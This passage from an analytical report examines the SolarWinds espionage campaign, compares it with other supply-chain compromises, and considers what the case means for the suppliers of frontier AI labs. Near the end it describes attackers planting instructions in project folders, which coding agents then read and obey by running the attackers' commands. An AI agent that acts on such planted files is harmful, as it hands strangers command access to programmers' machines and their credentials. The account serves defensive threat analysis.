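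With the stolen key, the intruder can forge tokens on his own computer, without any connection to the victim's network. Deleting Orion removes the backdoor, but the key still works. Each token expires, but he can make new ones until the victim replaces the key and the cloud service stops accepting the old one. Even that isn't enough if he has created other accounts or credentials for himself.

FireEye worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature of SUNBURST that shut the backdoor down. Mandia told Congress that this made the backdoor very hard to use but did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network. Neuberger called the identity part of a network "the hardest to clean up", according to HSToday's *Neuberger*. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021), officials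 said some of the independent reviews of the nine federal agencies' clean-up were still unfinished in mid-March, three months after the disclosure.

Writers disagree about who should have prevented this. Microsoft (2021) wrote that customers who let the cloud rely on their own machines create an extra "seam" they need to secure. Herr and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the cloud providers, arguing that customers can do their share only if they can defend the technology. Microsoft's point is technically right, since a cloud service that accepts a customer's signature is only as safe as the customer's key. But Microsoft sold many of these customers the products on both sides of that seam, so it had more influence over the design than they did.

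### FireEye's testing tools

The operators stole some of the tools used by FireEye's *red team*, which attacks customers' systems with their permission to find weaknesses. According to FireEye (2020), the tools ranged from simple scripts for scouting a network to whole frameworks resembling Cobalt Strike. Many were already public, and none contained a *zero-day exploit*, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

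FireEye did not expect the stolen tools to help the intruders much. It published more than 300 countermeasures on the day it announced the break-in, and more than 500 by the time Mandia testified in February 2021. He knew of no attacker who had used the tools by then. The US government was more worried. In a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, the Treasury mentioned the theft and warned of what could follow if the tools became public.

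A security company that has lost its tools has an obvious reason to play down the loss. However, FireEye had given everyone the means to detect the tools, so others would have had a good chance of noticing if attackers had used them widely.

FireEye reported in its filing that the operators "primarily sought information related to certain government customers", so they may not have come for its tools. The company had no evidence that they had taken data from the main systems where it stored information from its investigations for customers.

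### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft found a tampered version of Orion in its own systems in December 2020 and removed it. It also noticed unusual activity in accounts that could read its source code. The operators had first viewed a file in late November, around the time FireEye was following up on its own alert, and they kept trying to get back in until early January 2021.

The operators opened only a few files in nearly all the Microsoft code repositories they entered, and they found those files by searching. In a small number of repositories they went further, in some cases downloading code. Those repositories held parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform; Exchange, its email software; and Intune, which manages phones and other devices. The Azure parts included code for security and identity.

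Microsoft concluded from the search terms that the operators were looking for *secrets*, such as passwords and keys that programmers leave in code by mistake. It checked current and older versions of the code and found no working credentials for its live services. It also found no evidence that the operators had reached customers' data or used Microsoft's systems to attack others, and it said they had been unable to forge logins to its corporate domains.

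The January attempts are weak evidence against deliberate restraint, because the operators kept trying after the campaign became public. But the operators had already broken into Microsoft, so their behavior there is a poor guide to how they would have treated the thousands of organizations they had ignored.

### Mimecast's certificate

Mimecast filters and archives email for other companies. The operators obtained a certificate from Mimecast that certain of its products used to connect to customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

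Mimecast also ran Orion. Mimecast (2021) reports that the operators first got in through SUNBURST, then reached a group of Windows servers in the part of its network that served customers. There they obtained certificates and information about customers' connections. They used one certificate to connect to the Microsoft 365 systems of a "low single-digit number" of customers from internet addresses that did not belong to Mimecast. Microsoft noticed the connections and told Mimecast in January 2021.

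The operators thus went through two trusted vendors in a row, using SolarWinds to get into Mimecast and Mimecast to get into the mail systems of companies that may never have bought anything from SolarWinds. They were also selective at Mimecast, since many more customers had connections that depended on the certificate.

Cancelling the certificate immediately would have cut off the customers who relied on it, so Mimecast issued a new one and asked them to switch. Microsoft disabled the old one after most had done so. Until then, anyone who held the stolen key could still have used it, even if Mimecast had removed Orion from its own network.

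The operators may also have copied encrypted credentials that customers in the United States and Britain had stored with Mimecast, though the company knew of no case in which anyone had decrypted or misused them. The operators downloaded some source code, but Mimecast judged it too incomplete to build or run any part of its service. The company also checked its build process and found no tampering.

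Mimecast's account is unusually full, but it calls for some caution because the company was one of the four the SEC penalised in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mimecast's penalty was $990,000 for minimising the attack.

### Three possible motives

The operators may have wanted to know what defenders knew about them. A security company's files may show which of the spies' tools it recognises and which of their victims have noticed something. Consistent with this, the operators pursued several security companies despite the risk, and at Unisys they got into the mailboxes of the senior IT staff, who would probably have discussed anything suspicious.

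FireEye's case gives this motive only limited support. The stolen tools imitated methods that were mostly public, so the SVR would have learned little from them about what FireEye could detect. Information about FireEye's government customers might have included investigations of Russian hackers, but an intelligence service would want information about foreign governments anyway.

The operators may also have been looking for flaws in source code. Mistakes are usually easier to find in source code than in the finished product, and a flaw in Exchange or Azure would be useful against many organisations. iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code* points out that the code they accessed included the part that authenticates customers, and abusing authentication was one of their main methods.

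Microsoft's finding about the search terms suggests that the operators were looking for secrets such as passwords, which they could use the same day, whereas finding a flaw in source code can take months. They could have done both, by searching for secrets while they had access and reading the downloaded code later, where Microsoft couldn't watch them. Mimecast said its stolen code was incomplete, but the operators could still have looked for flaws in it, since a single file can contain one.

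The third motive, *reaching the firms' customers*, has the best evidence because the operators acted on it. They used Mimecast's certificate to enter other companies' mail systems. They had already reached customers through a vendor on a larger scale at SolarWinds, where they read source code and email before tampering with the product. Neuberger warned in February 2021 that the compromised technology companies included some "whose products could be used to launch additional intrusions", and gave this as a reason to expect that investigators would find more victims.

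Neither Microsoft nor Mimecast found that the operators had altered its products. Neuberger was describing a possibility, and the certificate is the one limited case of it in the public record since then for these two companies.

Technology companies could have made up so many of the known victims for reasons other than these motives. Orion's customers were organisations with networks large enough to need monitoring, and many such organisations are technology companies. Microsoft's early count, in which IT companies were the largest group, covered only its own customers. The operators also chose targets by their internal domain names, so a famous technology company was easier to recognise than an obscure agency. The operators' actions inside the networks are better evidence of their aims than the number of technology companies they entered.

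### Spying, sabotage and preparing for sabotage

*Espionage* is obtaining information secretly. *Sabotage* is deliberately damaging or disrupting a system, or something that depends on it. *Preparing for sabotage* is getting and keeping access to do the damage later, for instance in a war.

The same access can serve all three. An intruder who controls Orion with administrator rights can read a router's settings or switch the router off. A forged token for an administrator's account lets him read mail and may also let him delete it. SUNBURST could start any program the operators sent it, whether the program copied files or destroyed them. A spy and a saboteur waiting to act also behave alike for months, because both study the network and try to avoid notice.

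Neuberger said that a compromise of this scope in government and the technology industry was more than a single incident of espionage, and that the concern was "the ability for this to become disruptive". Two months later, the White House also said that the SVR could have disrupted thousands of systems. Both statements describe what the operators could have done. In the same document as its warning, the White House called the campaign espionage and offered no evidence of a plan to damage anything.

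The operators' behaviour also points to espionage. They read mail and files, and most of their known victims had information a foreign government would want. They also used the *stop* reply to deliberately disable at least some of their backdoors, which is harder to reconcile with preparing for sabotage. A saboteur waiting for a crisis benefits from every extra network he could shut down, even if the organisation has nothing worth reading, and keeping a backdoor that reports once a month is little trouble.

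This argument covers only the organisations the operators gave up. They may have kept some of the others partly for later use, and an outsider could not tell whether they had. A government can also change the purpose of an intrusion, and the intruders could carry out the new orders with the access they already had.

### Was it discriminate?

An operation is *discriminate* if it affects its intended targets and largely spares everyone else. The word comes from the law of war, which forbids armies to attack civilians or use methods that can't distinguish civilians from military targets. Peacetime spying has no equally settled rule, so people who call the SolarWinds campaign discriminate or indiscriminate are usually arguing about what states ought to accept from each other.

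Some thought this kind of espionage should be accepted. When the United States announced sanctions in April 2021, Representative Jim Langevin said the incident looked like traditional espionage, which states have historically not treated as irresponsible. He wanted the administration to explain its new policy, which seemed to him to depend on Russia's earlier recklessness and the cost of cleaning up, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). The law firm Steptoe noted "significant controversy" about punishing what many would regard as ordinary intelligence work.

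Considerable evidence supports the view that the espionage was selective. The operators entered about a hundred of the thousands of organisations they could have entered, shut down backdoors they didn't need, and caused no reported damage. Mandia, speaking as a victim, testified that they did nothing indiscriminate in FireEye's network.

In December 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the company's blog that the SolarWinds operation was "not 'espionage as usual'" but an act of recklessness. He acknowledged that the operators had followed up in a "narrower and more focused fashion", but he objected that they had first put a backdoor into thousands of networks to reach a few. He thought this was an attack on the trust and reliability of the world's critical infrastructure. CRN's *Microsoft President Brad Smith* (2021) reports that a month later he called the operation an "indiscriminate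 global assault on the tech supply chain", though he also said it would be naive to ask governments to stop spying.

The White House similarly justified its sanctions by citing the scope of the compromise and the "undue burden" on victims, mostly private companies, who had to pay for an unusually expensive clean-up. The US Treasury Department listed the compromise among the "most dangerous and disruptive" cyberattacks in recent history. "Dangerous" is defensible, but "disruptive" is an exaggeration unless it refers to the clean-up, because there is no public sign that the operators themselves disrupted anything.

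Counting only the customers the operators entered leaves out the cost to everyone else. A customer whose backdoor had received a *stop* could not know in December 2020 that the operators had lost interest. It still had to disconnect Orion, search its records and perhaps rebuild the server, as it would have if they had been interested. To illustrate with invented figures, if this work cost $10,000 for each of 17,900 customers the operators never entered, and a full investigation cost $1 million for each of 100 they did, the first group would have paid $179 million in total and the second $100 million.

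Langevin's side can answer that discovery caused those costs, and that the operators had tried hard to avoid it. Every espionage operation that is exposed does leave somebody with a clean-up. But after an operation that used forged emails, the spies' targets pay most of the cost. When spies tamper with a shared product, much of the cost falls on people of no interest to them, and any intelligence service could have predicted that.

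Smith's point about trust is plausible but harder to assess. If customers delay updates out of fear, criminals have longer to exploit flaws that the updates would have fixed, which could harm people who never used Orion. Smith does not measure this effect in his post. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the argument, because the company depends on customers installing its updates promptly. Describing the campaign as an assault on everyone also draws attention away from the weaknesses in Microsoft's identity products that Herr and colleagues criticise.

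The United States spies on other governments too, and a rule against tampering with any vendor's software would bind its own agencies. Smith wanted such a rule and called on governments to expressly forbid "broad and reckless" tampering of this kind and declare that it falls outside international law, which suggests that he didn't think the existing rules were clear enough. The White House was more careful not to claim, in its passage on SolarWinds, that Russia broke international law. It objected to the operation's scope and burden, which leaves room, perhaps deliberately, for a smaller operation through a vendor.

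Each side is right about part of the operation. The operators were selective about whose mail they read, but they put backdoors on servers indiscriminately. The backdoors deserve more weight than Langevin's side gives them, because they burdened organisations the operators had no quarrel with. Planting them was still far less serious than an openly destructive attack like NotPetya.

The operators could have been somewhat more careful by giving SUNBURST a list of intended victims and having it shut down everywhere else without reporting back. It was already built not to run on servers with certain domain names. They would have needed to know the victims' internal domain names in advance, and an analyst who found the backdoor might have been able to work out the list. Even then, thousands of servers would have had unauthorized code on them, and once the compromise became public, their owners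 would still have had to remove the code and check what it had done. The operators could have spared them only by leaving Orion alone and breaking into their targets one at a time.

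## Whether one campaign is evidence of a pattern

People often cite the SolarWinds campaign as a sign of how capable states now spy. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state reached thousands of organisations through one vendor.
2. It pursued only about a hundred of them.
3. It chose those for their value to an intelligence service.
4. So capable states prefer this method and will use it again.

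The public record supports the first two premises well, and the argument requires only that some state ran the operation. The third premise is probably right for most victims, though the operators advanced some backdoors based on little more than a name.

The conclusion goes well beyond the premises, generalizing from one state to capable states and from something the SVR did once to something that states *prefer*. Showing that the SVR prefers vendors would require knowing how many of its operations start in other ways. Even in this campaign, the SVR did not reach every victim through Orion.

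"Prefer" is also ambiguous. It could mean that states would rather go through a vendor than send forged emails, or only that a state which has already got in through a vendor would rather pursue a few customers than all of them. Other cases can test the narrower second claim fairly easily, but the broader first claim is much harder to test.

### Other cases

Herr and colleagues list seven earlier operations to show that SolarWinds had precedents, and their dataset contains 138 software supply chain incidents from roughly a decade. Because they chose the seven for their likeness to SolarWinds, the list doesn't show how common such operations are. The most useful cases for comparison are those where investigators could see both how many machines the attackers reached and what they did next.

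One of the seven is CCleaner, a free program that deletes unneeded files from home computers. In 2017 attackers hid a backdoor in one version of it to get into large companies. Avast, the security company that owned CCleaner, reports in *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) that 2.27 million PCs had the tampered version. Of these, 1,646,536 contacted the attackers' command server and 40 received a second malicious program.

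The attackers used stored lists to choose which PCs to target. Talos, the research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, obtained files from the command server and found that it compared each PC's domain, internet address and machine name with these lists. The listed domains belonged to well-known technology companies, including Cisco. PCs from governments and banks had also connected to the server, and the attackers could have added them to the lists at any time.

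The attackers changed their target list during the campaign. The two organisations with the most infected PCs were no longer on it when the server was taken offline, which suggests to Avast that the attackers removed them after delivering the second program. The logs also suggest that the attackers, like the SolarWinds operators, checked which companies had been infected and didn't only wait for those already on their list.

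In 2018, attackers tampered with ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and updates their software. They put their list of targets inside the backdoor itself, which is roughly what the SolarWinds operators could have done to spare other customers. The tampered version hashed each of the computer's MAC addresses, which identify its network adapters, and compared the hashes with a built-in table. If it found a match, it downloaded another program. Otherwise it wrote a small file containing a date one week ahead and did nothing anyone would notice.

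Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports more than 600 target MAC addresses, taken from over 200 samples of the backdoor. The attackers must have collected these addresses beforehand, perhaps in an earlier break-in. They also identified targets more carefully than the SolarWinds operators, who apparently mistook a window manufacturer for Microsoft. One listed address belonged to a VMware virtual adapter and was the same for every user of a certain version of the software, so the attackers also required a match with the computer's real Ethernet card, according to Kaspersky's longer account (2019).

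The ASUS case also shows the drawback of a built-in list, because Kaspersky recovered every address from the hashes. The addresses did not immediately identify the targets, since a MAC address doesn't name the machine's owner. When the story broke, Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, told Dark Reading that the real targets "remain unknown".

In 2023 attackers got into the build environment of 3CX, which makes a program for phone calls over the internet. They had first broken into 3CX through a tampered trading program that an employee had installed, so compromising one vendor gave them access to another, much as SolarWinds had given access to Mimecast. The 3CX backdoor collected system information and browser histories. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023) found a fuller backdoor, Gopuram, on fewer than ten machines and noted the attackers' particular interest in cryptocurrency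 companies. 3CX had 600,000 customers, a figure often given as the number of victims, but MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* says that only a subset of systems were affected. It also lists defence companies among the later targets.

The breach of BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff control other people's computers remotely, is a smaller case. In December 2024 the company told the US Treasury that an intruder had obtained a key to its cloud service. The Treasury told Congress that the intruder had used the key to reach employees' workstations and some unclassified documents, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers. The number of others the intruder could have reached is not public, so the case provides little evidence about whether the intruder was selective.

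The attackers who compromised Notepad++, a text editor popular with programmers, chose their victims before sending them anything. In 2025 they broke into the server that hosted the project's website and redirected certain users' update traffic to malicious files, while other users got the genuine update. The developers did not disclose how many users were targeted, according to The Record. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes about a dozen attacked machines, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations, and Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* quotes him as saying that the victims he had talked to had interests in East Asia.

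The most recent case with a known second stage is DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images. From 8 April 2026, its official website offered signed installers containing a backdoor. Kaspersky (2026) saw several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. On most machines, the attackers tried to install only a program that listed the installed software, the running programs and the computer's name. About a dozen machines received a further backdoor, and one organisation, a Russian educational institution, later received a more complex one. Some of the attackers' commands contained misspelled file names and could not have worked, which suggests that a person was typing them for each victim.

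| Case | Actor, as attributed | Exposed | Pursued | How the attackers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | No firm attribution; some clues point to China | 2.27 million PCs | 40 PCs | List of domains, changed during the campaign |
| ASUS Live Update, 2018 | Probably BARIUM | Between about 500,000 and over a million computers (estimates) | Over 600 MAC addresses sought; number entered unknown | List built into the backdoor |
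| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | SVR (Russia) | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations | Case by case, after the backdoor reported |
| 3CX, 2023 | Lazarus (North Korea) | Unknown share of 600,000 customers | Fewer than ten machines seen by Kaspersky | Apparently after collecting system information |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Not public | 17 customers, including the US Treasury | Not public |
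| Notepad++, 2025 | Lotus Blossom (China), with moderate confidence | Not public | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky | Before delivery, by redirecting certain users |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | None | Several thousand infection attempts seen by Kaspersky | About a dozen machines | After profiling infected machines |

### What the comparison supports

In every case with usable figures, the attackers pursued a small part of what they could reach. The percentages are not comparable, though. CCleaner's 40 PCs were 0.0018% of the machines with the tampered version, while the figure for SolarWinds is around half a percent. This makes the SolarWinds attackers look less selective, but most of the CCleaner machines presumably belonged to private individuals of no interest to an intelligence service.

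Only about 10% of the systems affected in the DAEMON Tools compromise belonged to organisations. If Kaspersky saw 3,000 infected machines, a dozen selected targets would be 0.4% of the total but 4% of the 300 that belonged to organisations. A tiny share can therefore reflect a product's user base more than the attackers' restraint. Orion's customers were organisations, so the SolarWinds operators passed over many more plausible targets than the CCleaner attackers did, which makes SolarWinds better evidence of selectivity.

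Attackers also differ in why they choose their victims. Judging by their target list, the CCleaner attackers seem to have been looking for valuable technology, though some companies they considered, such as internet providers and domain registrars, could have led to further supply chain attacks. The 3CX attackers were at least partly after money. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Mandiant (called FireEye until 2021) attributes that operation to "financially-motivated" North Korean state hackers. Kaspersky could not tell whether the DAEMON Tools attackers were spies or criminals looking for large companies to extort. So a small number of victims is not, by itself, a sign of espionage.

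The table lists seven cases but probably fewer than seven independent actors. In a press release, Kaspersky (2019) called the ASUS operation "probably related" to BARIUM, a group researchers had already linked to CCleaner. If that is right, one group was responsible for the two cases with the most exposed computers, and counting them separately exaggerates how widely states have adopted the method.

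Some of the attributions are also weak. Cisco Talos confirmed that the CCleaner backdoor shared code with an earlier group's malware, but called this "by no means proof". Avast thought the clues pointing to China would be easy to forge, so it looked at when the operator logged in to the command server. Few of the 83 logins were on Saturdays and almost none were on Sundays. If the operator started work at eight or nine in the morning, the login times fit a time zone four or five hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers parts of Russia and Central Asia but not China. Avast also acknowledged that several people in different places might have shared the work. Rapid7 has only moderate confidence that Lotus Blossom, a long-running Chinese espionage group, was behind the Notepad++ compromise.

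Even with these doubts, the cases suggest that hackers working for at least three states have compromised vendors and then chosen which of their customers to target. This supports the narrower reading of "prefer" but not the broader one, because the table includes only vendor compromises and so cannot show how often the same hackers got in some other way.

### What the SVR did afterwards

The SVR's later operations are a better test, since they show what one service did when it had a choice. The service kept going after vendors, but mostly for their accounts. In October 2021 Microsoft reported that the SVR's hackers had targeted more than 140 resellers and technology service providers since May and had got into as many as 14. The hackers wanted the resellers' access to their clients' systems, and they used phishing and guessed passwords to get it, so a spy can go through a vendor and still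 use simple methods.

In December 2023 American, British and Polish agencies warned that the SVR had been exploiting a flaw in TeamCity, a program that many software companies use to run their builds. This gave the SVR an obvious chance to repeat the Orion operation, since an intruder on a TeamCity server could try to tamper with builds as SUNSPOT had done at SolarWinds. The agencies had seen no sign that the SVR had used its access this way, and they said the known victims were few and seemed to have been chosen opportunistically.

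In the same months, the SVR's hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email. Starting in late November 2023, they tried common passwords until one worked on an old test account. From there they reached the mailboxes of senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said the hackers first looked for information about their own group, which supports the idea that the SolarWinds operators also wanted to know what defenders knew about them. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords or keys that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the hackers tried to use them.

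The group's later known campaigns were simpler still. In October 2024 Microsoft described phishing emails to thousands of people at more than 100 organisations, with an attachment that connected the recipient's computer to the attackers' server. In August 2025 Amazon reported that the group had planted code on legitimate websites. The code sent about a tenth of visitors to fake security pages designed to trick them into giving the attackers access to their Microsoft accounts.

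No public report shows the SVR shipping a second tampered product. This counts against the claim that it prefers that method, especially since it had access to build servers in 2023. Tampering with Orion took more than a year of work, and the SVR may have decided that guessing passwords is a better use of its time. It may also have tried again and failed, or succeeded undetected. Undetected success is less likely for the earlier years. The SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for about 23 months, so a similar operation begun in 2021 would probably have come to light by now, but one begun in 2025 could easily still be secret.

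### Attackers who did not select

Attackers who compromise a vendor don't always select among its customers. In 2017 NotPetya, which the American and British governments blame on the GRU, spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and wrecked computers far beyond Ukraine. Criminal gangs have also attacked as many victims as they could reach. In 2023 the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and copied data from more than 2,000 organisations to extort money from them. The REvil gang had earlier used Kaseya's software to extort the customers of Kaseya's clients.

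Most of these cases fit the rule for when operators should pursue a victim, because saboteurs, like ransomware gangs, reveal themselves anyway. The 3CX attackers also wanted money, but they had to stay hidden inside a cryptocurrency company until they could steal from it, and they were selective. An attacker's need for secrecy therefore seems to predict selection better than whether the attacker works for a state. Storm-0940 fits this pattern less well, because it mainly steals data but tried to sign in to ConnectWise's customers one after another.

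The cases thus support the claim that if attackers reach many customers through a vendor and need to stay hidden, they usually pursue only a few of those customers. This claim is narrower than the usual conclusion from SolarWinds, but more than one campaign supports it.

### The campaigns nobody found

All these cases were discovered, which could mislead us. If the SolarWinds operators had left FireEye and other security companies alone, their campaign might have gone on much longer or never become public.

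The ASUS operation almost went undetected. It ended in November 2018, and Kaspersky discovered it the following January. Two users had posted on Reddit about strange ASUS updates while it was running, but the posts did not lead to its discovery. The code had run on the computers of more than 57,000 Kaspersky customers. Because it did nothing noticeable on machines that were not on its target list, Kaspersky considered its odd behaviour "almost impossible to discover".

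Known cases therefore understate how often attackers do this. They probably also understate how selective the attackers are, because each extra victim is another chance of discovery. Suppose that spies run 100 campaigns, that half of them pursue 10 victims each and half pursue 100, and that every victim independently carries a 1% risk of exposing the campaign:

| Victims per campaign | Campaigns | Chance of discovery | Expected number discovered |
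|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 63.4% | 31.7 |

Campaigns here pursue 55 victims on average, but discovered campaigns pursue about 88. An outsider would see roughly 36 campaigns and conclude that small ones are rare, although half of all campaigns are small.

The delivery method also affects how likely a campaign is to be discovered. When attackers send a tampered file to every customer, any customer might examine their copy. The Notepad++ attackers left far less behind because they sent malicious updates only to selected targets. The Record notes that such attacks may leave little forensic evidence when they affect few users. The best-hidden campaigns may therefore resemble the Notepad++ attack more than the SolarWinds one.

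Early counts of pursued victims tend to be too low, which makes a campaign look more selective than it was. Avast at first believed that CCleaner's second program had never run, as it wrote in *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers*, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also ran its security software. Cisco Talos then found 20 machines that had received the program, in a database that covered only four days. Investigators later found a backup of the older records, which raised the total to 40, but the backup has a 40-hour gap.

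The figures from Kaspersky's customers have the same weakness. A dozen machines in its data could mean several dozen worldwide. The company is Russian, and the United States banned sales of its software in 2024, so it has little data from American networks. The DAEMON Tools machines that received the further backdoor were in Russia, Belarus and Thailand, but this partly reflects where Kaspersky has customers. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous for the true number to be most of several thousand machines.

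The sample probably also overrepresents espionage against security companies, because those victims are the most likely to detect an intrusion and disclose it. Campaigns that avoided such companies are more likely to be missing from the table.

The bias's effect on the claim that states prefer vendors is less clear. The count misses hidden vendor compromises, but it also misses many successful phishing emails, and nobody knows which gap is larger. Publicity distorts the comparison further, because a backdoor in a product with thousands of customers gets hearings in Congress, while a stolen password at one ministry may get a paragraph in a trade magazine.

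### How far the case should move an estimate

By December 2020, the CCleaner and ASUS cases had shown that attackers could reach huge numbers of computers through a vendor and then pursue very few of them. The SolarWinds compromise was attributed to a state much more firmly, and it involved a product with deep access to the networks of governments and large companies. It should have raised most people's estimate of the chance that some intelligence service would do this again. Anyone who knew the earlier cases already had a high estimate, so theirs should have risen only a little.

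The SolarWinds compromise is weak evidence that capable states *prefer* to spy by tampering with vendors' products, even though confidence in that claim had more room to rise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone in 2019 gave the claim a 20% chance of being true. If states do prefer this method, the chance of at least one large exposed campaign within a few years might be 90%. If they use it only occasionally, the chance might still be 60%, because one campaign is enough. Learning of SolarWinds would then raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%.

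The lack of a second known case since then lowers the estimate again. Suppose the chance that no second product tampered with by the SVR would come to light by 2026 is 50% if states prefer the method and 80% if they don't. The estimate then falls to about 19%, slightly below where it started. Other reasonable numbers would give a somewhat different result, but only extreme ones would let a single campaign support the confident claim that this is how states now spy.

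For a vendor's customers, the more practical question is how likely attackers would be to pursue them if they installed the next tampered update. Based on SolarWinds, the average chance would be about 0.5%, but it would differ greatly between customers. Suppose that 180 of 18,000 customers are obvious intelligence targets, and that they account for 80 of the 90 that the operators pursue. An obvious target then has a 44% chance of being pursued, and any other customer has about a 0.06% chance.

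## What the case implies for the suppliers of frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other technology companies it depends on many suppliers, and spies could try to reach it through one of them, as the SVR reached its victims through SolarWinds. The worry rests on four premises:

1. States want what the labs hold.
2. Labs give suppliers standing access to their systems.
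3. An attacker inside a supplier can pick out the lab among the supplier's customers.
4. The lab would not notice the attacker in time.

If all four premises are true, a state that breaks into one of a lab's suppliers will probably go on to the lab and leave with something it wanted. Neither the argument nor the SolarWinds case establishes how often states will break into suppliers. The case bears mainly on the third and fourth premises, while the first two need evidence about AI companies.

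### What a state would want

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can run the model on their own machines and train it further without the lab knowing how they use it.

Labs also have research secrets, such as unpublished training methods and the results of experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls the most important of these "algorithmic insights" and compares their value with that of weights. A thief who steals weights has one model that works immediately. To use a stolen method, he needs the computers, data and engineers to train a model himself, but he can use the method in every model he trains afterwards.

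Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. A thief who had learned the method before it was published could have made all his later models more useful.

The RAND study cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power. If a training run costs $1 billion with the latest methods, it would cost about $2.8 billion with last year's. No theft would save the whole $1.8 billion, because labs publish some methods and rivals rediscover others. But even a tenth of that, $180 million, would pay for a lot of espionage.

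Google Threat Intelligence Group has the best public evidence that states are after such material. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers the second quarter of the year. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found that spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models. Google's example of a state group is UNC6508, which it links to China. The group sought AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

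None of those institutions is described as a frontier lab, and AI was only one of the group's interests. Hiru News, summarising an earlier Google report on what appears to be the same campaign, says the hackers also wanted information on military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research. That campaign ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by *advanced persistent threats*, the industry term for well-resourced hackers who usually work for a state. This is consistent with the later report, because stealing a university's research is not an attack on a frontier model. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good on what China's hackers want, but much weaker on what they have tried to take from labs.

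The evidence for the method concerns the SVR, a Russian agency, while the evidence for the motive concerns China. This difference matters less because hackers linked to China have also reached their targets through vendors. The CCleaner attackers, who may have been Chinese, had a list of technology companies to target.

### How much effort a state might spend

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of *operational capacity*, according to what they can put into one operation. It introduced the tiers in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them unchanged:

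| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
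| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top states, for their highest priorities |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The SolarWinds campaign probably belongs in OC4 or a little above it. It lasted longer than a year, but its staff and budget are not public.

The OC tiers describe the effort behind one operation, but an operation through a supplier can reach many targets at once. If the SVR spent $10 million and pursued 100 organisations, it spent an average of $100,000 on each. A company that no state would spend $10 million on may still be worth $100,000, especially once the state has already paid to get into the supplier. This matters most for smaller AI companies, since a frontier lab is probably worth an OC4 operation of its own.

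### Which suppliers have a way in

How much access a given supplier has at a given lab is mostly not public. The table shows what each kind of supplier typically needs for its work:

| Supplier | Standing access | What an intruder there might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Owns machines that train and run the models | Weights, training code |
| Identity service | Decides who can log in to what | Whatever the employees it vouches for can open |
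| Monitoring tool | Watches many machines, sometimes with administrator rights | A map of the network and many logins, as with Orion |
| Open-source package | Runs inside the lab's own software and on its build servers | Source code, passwords and keys |
| Data contractor | Writes or grades training examples to the lab's instructions | What the lab wants its next model to learn |
| Outside evaluator | Tests models before release | An unreleased model's behaviour, usually not its weights |
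| Coding agent | Reads code and runs commands on a programmer's machine | Source code, and any passwords on that machine |

Data contractors and evaluators are not always trusted vendors in the sense that SolarWinds was. If a contractor works on its own computers and sends back a file that someone at the lab checks, an intruder at the contractor learns what the lab has told the contractor but gets no route into the lab's systems. RAND's list of supply chain attacks covers this case separately, as "vendors with access to information", and that access may be enough for an intruder who wants research secrets.

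The coding agent, an AI agent that writes software, is the newest kind of supplier in the table. It often has the same permissions as the programmer who uses it. A lab can use its own agent, which removes one outside company, but the agent still reads files that outsiders wrote.

Attackers already plant instructions for coding agents. Dustmaker, a program that steals credentials, hides files in the project folders where these agents look for their settings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese article on the same Google report, explains that the agent reads the planted settings and runs the attacker's commands, so the programmer never has to start the malicious code himself. An agent that obeys such files without asking in effect gives whoever wrote them standing permission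 to run commands.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise without an outside attacker. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show an employee material from projects he isn't cleared for. An intruder who has taken over that employee's account could ask the assistant for the same material.

### Mistral, OpenAI and a package for web applications

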